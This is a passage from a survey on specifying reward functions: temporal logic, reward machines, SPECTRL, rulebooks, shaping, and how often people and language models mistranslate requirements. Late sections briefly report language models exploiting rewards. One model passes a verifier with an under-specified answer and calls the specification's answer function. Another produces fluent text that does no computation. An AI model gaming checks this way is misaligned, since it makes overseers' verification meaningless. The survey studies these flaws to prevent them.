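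Papers rarely specify which configuration of a grading library they used, although Xin found that two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the rewritten answers. In the software tasks, the issue given to the agent may also omit requirements that the tests check.

The audits also differ in scale. Knox and colleagues could read 19 papers, but every task in SWE-Gym has its own tests and is in effect a separate reward function. People can't read thousands of these closely, so the auditors relied on language models and ran code to check the models' verdicts. This let them estimate how common each fault was across a whole collection.

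An audit of a grader may also go out of date sooner. A collision penalty that is too small stays too small whichever algorithm learns from it, whereas Huang and colleagues' graders made more mistakes on the answers of stronger models. Alibaba's Qwen Team concludes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's errors on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training. They also caution that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used Qwen models, mostly on mathematics.

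## What restricted specification languages can and cannot rule out

A restricted specification language can make some mistakes impossible. For example, a designer cannot choose a bad weight in a language that has no weights. Researchers have designed several such languages for reinforcement learning tasks, but none of them prevents a designer from specifying the wrong objective.

### Requirements without weights

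*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes how true-or-false facts may change over time, such as whether a robot is at street 5. A *labelling function*, usually written in ordinary code, works out which facts hold in each state. G x means that x always holds, and F x means that x holds at least once. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that must visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2:

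F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A run either satisfies this formula or violates it, so ten visits to street 5 cannot make up for one trip through the parking lot, as they might under a weighted sum. Circling street 5 also gains nothing, because the first visit already meets the requirement.

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) adds numerical measurements and time windows. A task in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) requires the agent to visit regions A and B within three time units after every moment from 0 to 7. A run that misses B between times 0 and 3 fails, even if it visits B many times later.

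Standard LTL is defined over runs that never end, but most training runs do end, which can change what a formula requires. In an endless run, G F charger ("always, eventually, at the charger") requires a robot to keep returning to its charger. In a run that ends, the formula is true exactly when the robot is on the charger at the last step. A robot that charges every minute therefore fails if it finishes elsewhere, even though charging only at the last step would pass.

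### Rewards on a graph

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, write a reward function as a small graph. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and events in the environment move it from one to another. In its simple form, each move pays a fixed reward. One of their examples is a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

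| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Picks up coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office, nothing broken | End | 1 |

The only transition that gives any reward also ends the run, so the return cannot exceed 1. A program can establish this from the table without simulating the robot. In a larger machine, it could search for loops with a positive total reward, which might let an agent collect reward indefinitely. The designer would still have to decide which loops are intended, since a robot that makes repeated deliveries should be rewarded for each one.

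The general form of a reward machine gives much weaker guarantees, because each machine state can output an entire reward function instead of a number. As Toro Icarte and colleagues note, a machine with a single state can express any reward function that depends only on the current step. A designer could therefore put a faulty Python function inside such a machine, and the machine's structure would not rule out any of the function's errors.

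SPECTRL, a language introduced in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), removes the numbers too. The coffee task would look roughly like this:

(achieve has_coffee ; achieve at_office) ensuring nothing_broken

In the specification, the semicolon puts the two goals in order, and "ensuring" adds a condition that must hold throughout. Software turns the specification into a monitor that tracks progress and assigns shaped rewards. According to *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021), the aim is to maximise the probability that a run satisfies the specification.

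SPECTRL aims to maximize the probability that a robot satisfies its specification, which treats all failures alike. If the task is to fetch coffee without breaking a vase, a robot that never moves fails just as much as one that breaks the vase. Even if trying has a 1% chance of success and a 99% chance of breaking something, the best policy under this objective is still to try. SPECTRL prevents designers from setting the penalty for breakage too low only because it doesn't let them set one.

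### Priorities and advice

A *rulebook* ranks objectives by priority instead of weighting them. Each objective is a rule that measures how badly an outcome violates it. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

Suppose avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the lane. Drive A has no collisions but spends 40 seconds in the wrong lane, while drive B stays in its lane but has one collision. Drive A is better, and would be even with 4,000 seconds in the wrong lane. A weighted sum that subtracts 100 points per collision and 1 point per second in the wrong lane would rank A above B at 40 seconds but below B at 4,000.

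Strict priority among rules can make a car too cautious. If the top rule is to minimize the probability of a collision, lowering that probability by one in a billion justifies any delay, and staying parked is better than any drive with the slightest risk. The designer could ignore risks below some threshold, but choosing the threshold is much like choosing a weight.

*RLang* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues, 2022) presents a language designed to describe every part of a task, including how the world works and what the agent should do. A designer can state that a locked door needs a key, or suggest a route, without adding a bonus to the reward function. Bad advice might still slow learning, but it wouldn't count towards the return. However, RLang can also describe rewards, so designers can still put their hints in the reward function.

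### What declarations make checkable

Even a plain weighted sum becomes easier to check if the designer has to declare more about it. For the car on the 100-metre road, with a limit of 60 one-second steps, suppose the designer declares that progress adds 0 to 1 point per step and a crash subtracts 20. A program can then calculate that the return lies between −20 and 60 and warn that 21 steps of progress could outweigh a crash. The warning would be a false alarm because the road is only ten steps long, a fact the declared ranges don't include.

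Declared units also prevent unit mismatches. If a weight is in points per km/h and the speed reading is in metres per second, a program can multiply the reading by 3.6 or stop with an error. But a unit check can't determine whether the weight itself is sensible.

A notation can also require designers to mark whether a value comes from before or after the step, for example as x or x′, and reject anything ambiguous. In a reward machine, the labelling function receives the state before the step, the action and the state after it, so an event such as crossing a line has a definite meaning. The LTL labelling function above takes only one state at a time, so a designer would have to describe the crossing as being before the line now and past it at the next step.

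Finally, a notation can have designers write the task's reward separately from a potential Φ, which the software uses to calculate the shaping reward. Readers can then see the return with and without shaping. The software would not warn a designer who put a hint, such as a reward for being in the middle of the lane, in the task's reward, because no program can determine from a formula whether passengers value being there.

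### Why potential-based shaping is safe

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. To see its effect on the return, take a run of three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With discounting, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For a run of T steps, everything between the first and last states cancels in the same way:

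Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero in every final state, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). The agent does not control its starting state, so shaping changes the expected return of all policies by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. This also holds for runs that never end, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows.

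The terms cancel only if the shaping formula and the learning algorithm use the same discount factor. If a designer writes Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but the algorithm discounts by γ, the total contains an extra term, (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Φ(s_{t+1}), which depends on every later state in the trajectory. Software can prevent this by taking γ from the problem specification for both the formula and the algorithm.

A non-zero final potential can change which policy is best. Let Φ be minus the distance left on the 100-metre road, in tens of metres, so that Φ is −10 at the start and −5 halfway. The task reward is 10 for arriving and −3 for crashing. The road is icy, and any car that sets off will crash halfway. The table gives the undiscounted returns.

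| Reward | Stay parked until time runs out | Set off and crash halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0 | −3 |
| With shaping, final potential set to 0 | 10 | 7 |
| With shaping, final potential left as it is | 0 | 2 |

With a final potential of zero, shaping adds 10 to both returns, and staying parked remains 3 points better. In the last row, the car that crashes gains 5 points for getting halfway, which more than offsets the penalty of 3. With γ = 0.99 and the same mistake, staying parked would still be better, with a return of about 4.5 compared with 2.4, so a designer who tested only that setting might miss the error.

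Software that detects when a run has ended can automatically set the final potential, Φ, to zero, which would prevent the mistake behind two of the bug reports in *µPRL*. It also has to distinguish termination from truncation, because Φ should keep its usual value when a time limit cuts a run short.

### How well people write and read formulas

These guarantees apply to the specification as written, which may not be what the designer meant. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand LTL. They first had 90 students write and answer questions, then used the most revealing questions in three further rounds. Participants translated between English sentences and LTL formulas.

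| Participants | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when reading formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The students were taking an applied logic course. Error rates for everyday requirements are probably lower, because the researchers chose questions that had exposed misconceptions. Participants were also meant to work without tools that check what a formula means.

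The most common writing error was to leave out an "always". For example, a driving rule might say that whenever a siren sounds, the car must pull over and stay there. The correct formula is G(siren → G pulled_over), where the arrow means "if … then". Without the second G, the car has to be pulled over only while the siren is sounding. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 also misunderstood "x until y", which in LTL requires y to happen eventually.

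Even specialists make such errors. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports that 24 people connected with a 2023 research symposium on LTL for finite runs got 34% of their written formulas wrong. Students who answered a similar survey before any lecture on the subject got 66% wrong.

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,261 answers from about 254 users of an online tutor. Users got 23% wrong, even though the questions were multiple choice. Leaving out "always" was again the most common misconception. The tutor asks about each user's weak points, which probably raises the error rate.

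Checking someone else's specification is also hard. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) showed 62 people a grid-based game of capture the flag with a set of STL constraints on a player's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet them. Each judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who called every one valid would have been right about 50% of the time. Participants leaned towards answering "valid." When a specification allowed a losing plan, they missed the problem more often than they noticed it, possibly because they stopped looking after finding one plan that won. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Replacing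 the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference.

In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples helped people judge specifications. Participants in two groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a specification before calling it valid, or one losing route that obeyed it before calling it invalid. Fifty-five people completed the experiment, each judging ten specifications as valid or invalid, so random guessing would average 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 66% for those who drew routes, 67% for those who also learned whether their routes obeyed the specification, and 62% for a control group that drew none. The differences were not significant.

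In a game this small, a computer could search for losing plans more reliably than a person. But it would need a formal definition of winning, which the game's rules supply. In a real task, the designer is still trying to write such a definition.

None of these studies asked people to specify the same task in ordinary code. They show that errors are common in temporal logic, but not whether errors are more or less common there than in reward functions written in Python.

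### Translation by language models

Language models can write the formulas instead, and the best now do so fairly well. Schön and colleagues compared two large models with their own translator, which is small enough to run on a robot. The translator picks operators and facts from fixed lists, so everything it produces is a well-formed formula. The table shows how often each system's output meant the same as the reference formula.

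| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions for a mobile robot | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| 1,992 sentences, with types of formula absent from the training data | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

All of the small translator's rover formulas were well formed, but almost 5% had the wrong meaning, so a guarantee of correct form is not enough on its own. Even Claude Opus 5.5 mistranslated about 17 of the 599 rover commands in a single run. One example command is to blast a vein of ore and leave the blast zone within 60 seconds, so a single mistranslation could be serious.

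In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models translate sentences into linear temporal logic, using 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 68% correctly without examples, and success rates fell as the formulas grew. The formulas were random and often far more convoluted than a real requirement.

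Some of the apparent errors came from the test sentences, which language models had paraphrased. The researchers reviewed the paraphrases that no model translated correctly and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases. This raised the average score by about 9 to 11 percentage points.

Bayat and colleagues translate each formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it before the robot acts. This step should catch some errors, since people read formulas better than they write them. But Siu and colleagues found that English versions of specifications were no easier to check, so users may well approve a long sentence that doesn't mean what they want.

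In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), the user judges runs rather than formulas. The program keeps a list of every formula, up to a certain size, that fits the user's answers so far. It finds a run that one formula on the list accepts and another rejects, asks the user whether the run is acceptable, and deletes every formula that conflicts with the answer. In one example, a delivery robot must follow each pickup with a delivery before the next pickup. The program presents a run with two pickups and then one delivery, and the user's rejection eliminates a formula that would have allowed it.

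When the program compared all the remaining formulas, it identified all 36 test specifications, asking fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples. A simulated user answered every question correctly, but a real user who mislabelled one run could cause the program to permanently delete the right formula.

### What the notation leaves out

A restricted specification language can't express some requirements. A reward machine can count to a fixed number by having a state for each count, but it can't keep the unlimited tally needed to check whether a robot has made more deliveries than pickups. According to *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), SPECTRL can express any requirement that can be settled within a fixed number of steps. But the proof constructs the specification by spelling out runs step by step, so for a long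 task it would be too long for anyone to read.

How often this problem arises depends on the domain. Schön and colleagues found that eight patterns, such as "visit" and "avoid", covered 674 of the 678 reference formulas for their mobile robot. They chose the patterns after looking at those formulas, so coverage of new requirements could be lower. Requirements that are matters of degree are harder to express. For example, passengers prefer gentle braking to harsh, but a true-or-false formula needs a cut-off and treats all braking on the same side of it as equal.

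A reward given only when a run satisfies the whole specification is also sparse. If an untrained robot finds the coffee in one run out of 100, and then reaches the office in one out of 100 of those, it will get its first reward after about 10,000 runs. A potential that rises when the robot picks up the coffee would give it a signal about 100 times as often without changing the best policy. A reward machine's states make such a potential easy to define, and Toro Icarte and colleagues include automated shaping among the methods that use its structure.

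Each of these notations also depends on code outside it. The formula G ¬collision is only as reliable as the function that detects collisions. If that function reads a broken sensor that always returns zero, every run satisfies the requirement. If it checks the sensor once per second, it can miss a brief contact. Connecting a formula to the world is hard for language models too. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports a severe drop in accuracy when translators have to link the facts in a formula to specific conditions in the environment.

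## Which recorded flaws a restricted language would have prevented

Nobody appears to have tested a collection of recorded reward flaws to see which ones a restricted language would have prevented. The closest study, *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), trained agents on rewards generated from temporal-logic formulas and on hand-written rewards. The generated rewards led to better policies sooner, but the study didn't count the mistakes in either kind. The verdicts below therefore come from reasoning about the recorded cases, and others might classify some of them differently.

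Software engineers have run this kind of test on ordinary bugs. *To Type or not to Type* examined bugs that JavaScript programmers had later fixed. The researchers added type annotations, which state what kind of value each variable holds, to the code from just before each fix, then checked whether a type checker reported an error. *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) did the same for 210 Python projects, counting a bug as preventable only if the checker reported an error in the annotated faulty version and none in the fixed one. The checker would have prevented 15% of the bugs, about the same share as in JavaScript. It commonly missed bugs that came from changes in the specification.

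### The test and the verdicts

A flaw counts as *prevented* if a designer could not write it in the language, as *exposed* if a program could flag it from the specification alone, and as *untouched* otherwise. No existing language has every feature in the table, so each classification assumes a language with the feature in that row.

| Flaw | Recorded example | Language feature | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
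| Wrong trade-off between outcomes | CARLA's reward ranks a crash above staying parked | Ranked rules instead of weights | Bad weights prevented, bad rankings untouched |
| Shaping mixed with task reward | A penalty for every lane change | A separate place for a potential | Untouched |
| Non-zero final potential | Two reported bugs | Software that calculates the shaping | Prevented |
| Reward read from the wrong moment | Reacher's distance, measured before the arm moves | Marks for values before and after the step | Exposed |
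| Bonus paid in the wrong state | Ant's healthy bonus on the step when it falls | Bonuses that name a condition | Exposed |
| Sensor value silently zero | Ant's contact forces | Declared ranges | Untouched |
| Mismatched scales | Damage from 0 to 1 against progress in metres | Declared units and ranges | Exposed |
| Missing attribute | No term for comfort | None | Untouched |
| Silent redefinition | Meta-World's V2 rewards overwrote V1 | A fingerprint calculated from the specification | Exposed |
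| Incomplete reporting | No discount factor in the paper | Compulsory entries | Prevented, if authors publish the specification |
| Tuning to one algorithm | A reward that works well at only one learning rate | None | Untouched |
| Grader parsing errors | A grader rejects `\dfrac{1}{4}` | Declared answer types | Untouched |

A restricted language would not have prevented shaping, because a designer can always present a hint as a goal. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* generates the shaping from the requirement, so designers have less reason to add hints of their own, but they could still require the car to stay in the middle of its lane. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests self-driving systems against ranked rules, includes a rule that the car should minimise its deviation from the centreline, which was the most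 common hint in the driving audit.

A program can catch Reacher's mistake by flagging any term that depends only on the state before the step, since the current action can't affect it. The flag is only a warning, because some designers deliberately reward a state one step after the agent reaches it. Ant's contact sensor always reads zero because of a fault in the simulator. No such check would catch this, since zero is within the declared range and the formula is correct.

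The fingerprint is a short code that changes whenever the specification changes. It would have changed when Meta-World introduced new rewards, but not when Ant's contact penalty disappeared, because only the physics engine had changed.

A grader's parser has a similar role to a labelling function because it turns raw text into a value before the specification applies. Declaring that answers are exact fractions makes 0.25 and 1/4 count as equal, but only if the parser has recognised both. In any language, designers can still try ten specifications and keep the one that suits PPO. Moving all the hints into a potential function would limit the harm from this tuning, because changing the potential doesn't change which policies are best.

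A restricted language would clearly have prevented only a small part of the recorded flaws. Of the 35 reward faults that Thomas and colleagues counted, only the two non-zero final potentials are clear cases. Fifteen were suboptimal reward functions, and a program can't recognise most of those without knowing what the designer wanted.

### CARLA's reward as a ranked rulebook

Abouelazm and colleagues point out that designers have no intuitive guidelines for weighting the objectives of driving. Ranking the objectives removes the need for explicit weights. A rulebook based on CARLA's reward can therefore drop the weights, and it can also drop the speed term, which adds only 3 points to a one-kilometre drive. The table shows how badly each run violates the four remaining rules under the audit's assumptions.

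| Rank | Violation | Crash halfway | Parked | Clean drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collision damage | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Share of the car on the sidewalk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Share of the car in the opposite lane | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Metres of route left to drive | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |

The crash and the parked car differ on the top rule, so the parked car ranks higher and the 500 metres of progress does not affect their order. The parked car and the clean drive tie on the top three rules, and the clean drive ranks higher on distance. The order is now clean drive, parked car, crash. It no longer depends on the uncertain scale of CARLA's damage reading, because any positive reading is worse than zero.

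A designer could still rank progress first, and the crash would again rank above the parked car. That mistake is probably easier to see in a list of four rules than in a weight of 0.00002, but this is a guess. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on people.

The rulebook also has a fault that the original reward lacks. If a lorry breaks down in front of the car, passing it means entering the opposite lane. That violates a higher-ranked rule than stopping short of the destination does, so the car waits behind the lorry forever. Under CARLA's formula the car would pass, because it gets the lane penalty back when it returns to its lane. Real priorities also vary with the situation. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle.

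A standard learning algorithm needs a single number, and converting the ranking into one reintroduces a risk tolerance that nobody chose. Chang and colleagues score a run by adding up the weights of the rules it violates, where each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. Here the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The crash scores 8 + 2 + 1 = 11, the parked car 1 and the clean drive 0, which keeps the right order.

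They use this score to evaluate driving systems. If someone trained an agent to minimise its average, a drive that crashes with probability q would score 11q, and driving would beat parking whenever q was below 1/11. The audit's formula puts the indifference point at 10.5 km per collision, compared with thousands of kilometres for the drunk teenager. Adding one more rule just below collisions would raise it to 18.5 km, so the tolerated risk depends partly on how many rules the designer happens to list.

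An algorithm that applied the ranking strictly would fail the same check in the opposite direction, because the car would never leave its parking space.

### The healthy bonus as a rule about a state

Until version 5, Ant collected its healthy bonus on every step by default, including the step on which it fell. As a rule attached to a state, the bonus might look like this, with a prime for the state after the step:

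```
healthy  =  torso height between 0.2 m and 1 m
pay 1    if healthy′
end run  if not healthy′
```

The table shows an ant that falls on its third step. The last column shows what happens if the designer leaves out the prime in the reward rule.

| Step | Height before | Height after | Old code | `healthy′` | `healthy` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 m | 0.55 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 m | 0.40 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
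| 3 | 0.40 m | 0.15 m | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The run ends as soon as the ant is unhealthy, so every step starts in a healthy state, and forgetting the prime reproduces the old rewards exactly. The language doesn't prevent this bug, but the check for terms that ignore the result of the action would flag it.

No check can establish whether the definition of "healthy" is right. When the Farama Foundation announced version 5, it explained how to load other robots and gave each its own height range, such as 0.48 to 0.68 metres for a four-legged robot called ANYmal. If a user loaded ANYmal but kept Ant's range, the robot would still collect the bonus after sinking to 0.3 metres. The definition also depends only on height, so a robot lying on its back could count as healthy if its torso were high enough.

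### Hungry Thirsty without the four numbers

P25's reward function gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and never eat. Temporal logic formulas have no per-step rewards. A natural formula for the task is G F fed, or "always, eventually, fed", and an agent that never eats violates it. But one meal every thousand steps would satisfy the formula in an endless run, and in a run of 200 steps the agent only has to be fed at the end.

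P25 might then have added a deadline, such as a meal within 20 steps of any moment of hunger. On the 4 × 4 grid with food and water nine steps apart, that is just enough time to walk to the water, drink, walk back and eat. The agent becomes thirsty on 61% of its walks to the food and has to turn back for water. A full run needs roughly seven successful walks in a row, which would happen about 0.1% of the time. After the first late meal, the formula is false whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to eat again.

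A reward machine suits the task better because it can reward each meal. If it gives 1 whenever the agent eats and 0 otherwise, its return is essentially the task metric, and the researchers would have had no values to balance. But a reward machine would also accept P25's four numbers unchanged. A program that searched it for loops with a positive total reward would find the intended one, eating, which gives 1 per step. It would also find that staying hungry but not thirsty gives 0.3 per step, which the researchers would have had to recognise as a mistake.

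The loop check can flag a valid function and accept a flawed one. It flags P23's function, which gives a reward of 0.5 in the same state, even for layouts where the function is valid. It also accepts [−1, −0.05, 0, 0.1], which gives a positive reward only when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty. With food nine steps away, staying at the water averages about −0.14 per step under this function and fetching food about −0.41, so the agent would never eat. The machine doesn't include the grid, so the program can't account for the distance to the food.

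*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) adds a condition to the rewards that the agent must keep returning to certain marked states of the machine. In an endless version of Hungry Thirsty, marking the fed state would rule out any policy under which the agent permanently stops eating, but would still allow one under which it eats very rarely.

None of these notations would have corrected P25's belief that quenching thirst mattered more than satisfying hunger. The task counts only hunger, and thirst matters only because a thirsty agent can't eat. In a rulebook, P25's belief would become a rule against thirst ranked above a rule against hunger, and the best policy would again be to stay at the water.

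### Whether ordinary tests would do as well

Critics of restricted languages can argue that a few lines of ordinary test code would catch many of the same flaws, without anyone having to learn a new notation.

| Flaw | Ordinary test |
|---|---|
| Wrong trade-off between outcomes | Check that the parked car has a higher return than the crash |
| Non-zero final potential | Check that the discounted shaping rewards of a finished run add up to −Φ(s₀) |
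| Reward read from the wrong moment | Move the arm onto the target and check that the distance penalty for that step is zero |
| Bonus paid in the wrong state | Make the robot fall and check that it gets no bonus |
| Sensor value silently zero | Take random actions and check that some contact force is above zero |
| Silent redefinition | Replay a stored run after every update and compare the rewards |
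| Grader parsing errors | Grade reference answers rewritten in equivalent forms |

These tests cover seven of the twelve flaws, including the dead sensor and the parsing errors, which a restricted language would not have prevented. A configuration file with required fields would prevent incomplete reporting. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives some evidence that testing works in practice. Its test suite caught three exploits in a draft reward for a language model before training began, one of which was a fluent text that did no computation. According to the paper, any reward bug that a policy learns to exploit during training is stored in its weights, so correcting the code afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

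Type annotations are a low-effort compromise, since programmers can add them to one function at a time. In the projects that Khan and colleagues studied, mishandled empty values were among the most common causes of type faults. Reward code can have the same problem. For example, one of the driving reward functions rewards distance from the nearest vehicle, but sometimes no vehicle is nearby. With suitable annotations, a type checker would make the programmer handle that case, but it would accept a default of 0 metres as readily as one of 20. Khan and colleagues regard their 15% as a lower bound, because the bugs in their sample had already survived code review and testing.

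Tests can miss flaws because somebody has to think of each case. For example, a test would reveal highway-env's unpenalised off-road crash only if it combined the right setting with the right position. If the reward function were written in a restricted language, a program that calculates the range of every term would cover that combination automatically and report that the crash penalty can be zero. This may make a new language worthwhile for a reward function with many settings. For the four numbers in Hungry Thirsty, calculating the returns of two runs is much quicker.

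Version control would have stored both sets of Meta-World rewards, but it wouldn't have alerted a researcher who installed the newer set without reading the change history. Comparing the rewards against a stored run with known rewards would have revealed the difference the first time the researcher ran the test.

### Errors that move into the rules

Another objection is that a language only moves the errors into the definitions of its facts and rules. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) sorted 137 mistakes in formulas written by language models. The two largest groups were missing parts of the requirement (32) and wrongly formulated propositions, which are the true-or-false facts that a formula combines (29). A program could easily flag the two syntax errors and the 12 cases of propositions that the formula never used, but somebody would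 have to compare the formula with the requirement to find most of the other 123.

People's mistakes can be just as hard to detect automatically. In *Right or Wrong* (2024), a study of beginners writing software models, 29% of submissions had syntax or type errors that a program could detect. The beginners got only 37% right even in the kind of logic they handled best, so at least a third of all submissions were valid formulas that stated the wrong property. Formulas that involved time were often too permissive.

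A reward can be wrong even when a verifier proves that an answer meets its specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained language models to write programs and rewarded them when a verifier accepted the result. In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned zero would pass. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. A language could prevent the farm exploit by barring programs from calling functions that belong to the specification. It would still allow the cowbell specification, which is legal but requires too little.

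Rulebooks leave similar room for error inside each rule. Censi and colleagues accept any function that gives a violation score of zero or more, but they warn against a speed-limit rule that scores 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit. Under such a rule, slowing down after the first violation doesn't improve the score. Chang and colleagues measure how far a car intrudes on other vehicles' space, and they offer two formulas that can rank drives differently. Suppose one drive comes half a metre too close once, and another comes 10 centimetres too close ten times. The default formula takes the worst intrusion, so the second drive has the lower violation score, 0.1 to 0.5. The alternative adds up the intrusions, so the first has the lower score, 0.5 to 1.0. Each rule in the benchmark is a Python function, so it can still contain the ordinary coding mistakes of earlier rewards.

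Moving the errors may still be an improvement. A function called `healthy` is short, and an auditor can test it without training an agent. The benefit is smaller if the function depends on many sensor readings, or if designers trust it more because the formula around it is formal.

### What no notation supplies

Several rows of the table concern consistency, which a program can check without knowing what the task is for. For example, it can compare a potential with the rule for final states, or a unit with its weight. Judging trade-offs, missing attributes and the line between hints and goals requires knowing what people want. So does settling some details that seem technical, such as how low a robot can sink before it counts as fallen, or whether a grader should accept "C" when the reference answer is "(C)".

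Knox and colleagues suggest getting some of this information for driving by expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms add up without weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a *statistical life*, meaning a reduction in risk that prevents one death on average, at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose a one-kilometre trip is worth $2 and deaths are the only cost. Driving is then better than parking as long as the car kills fewer than one person per 5.8 million kilometres. This avoids both CARLA's overly small crash penalty and the strict rulebook's result that the car should never drive. A designer could write this reward as a plain weighted sum in Python, because the improvement comes from evidence about what people will pay to reduce small risks.

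Other outcomes are harder to put a monetary value on. The penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, lost time and sometimes prison, but they don't reflect the harm to other people. Passengers could rate their rides, but ratings can be biased, and asking for one after every trip may be too disruptive. Knox and colleagues suggest observing whether passengers choose the same service again, which designers can do only once the cars are carrying passengers.
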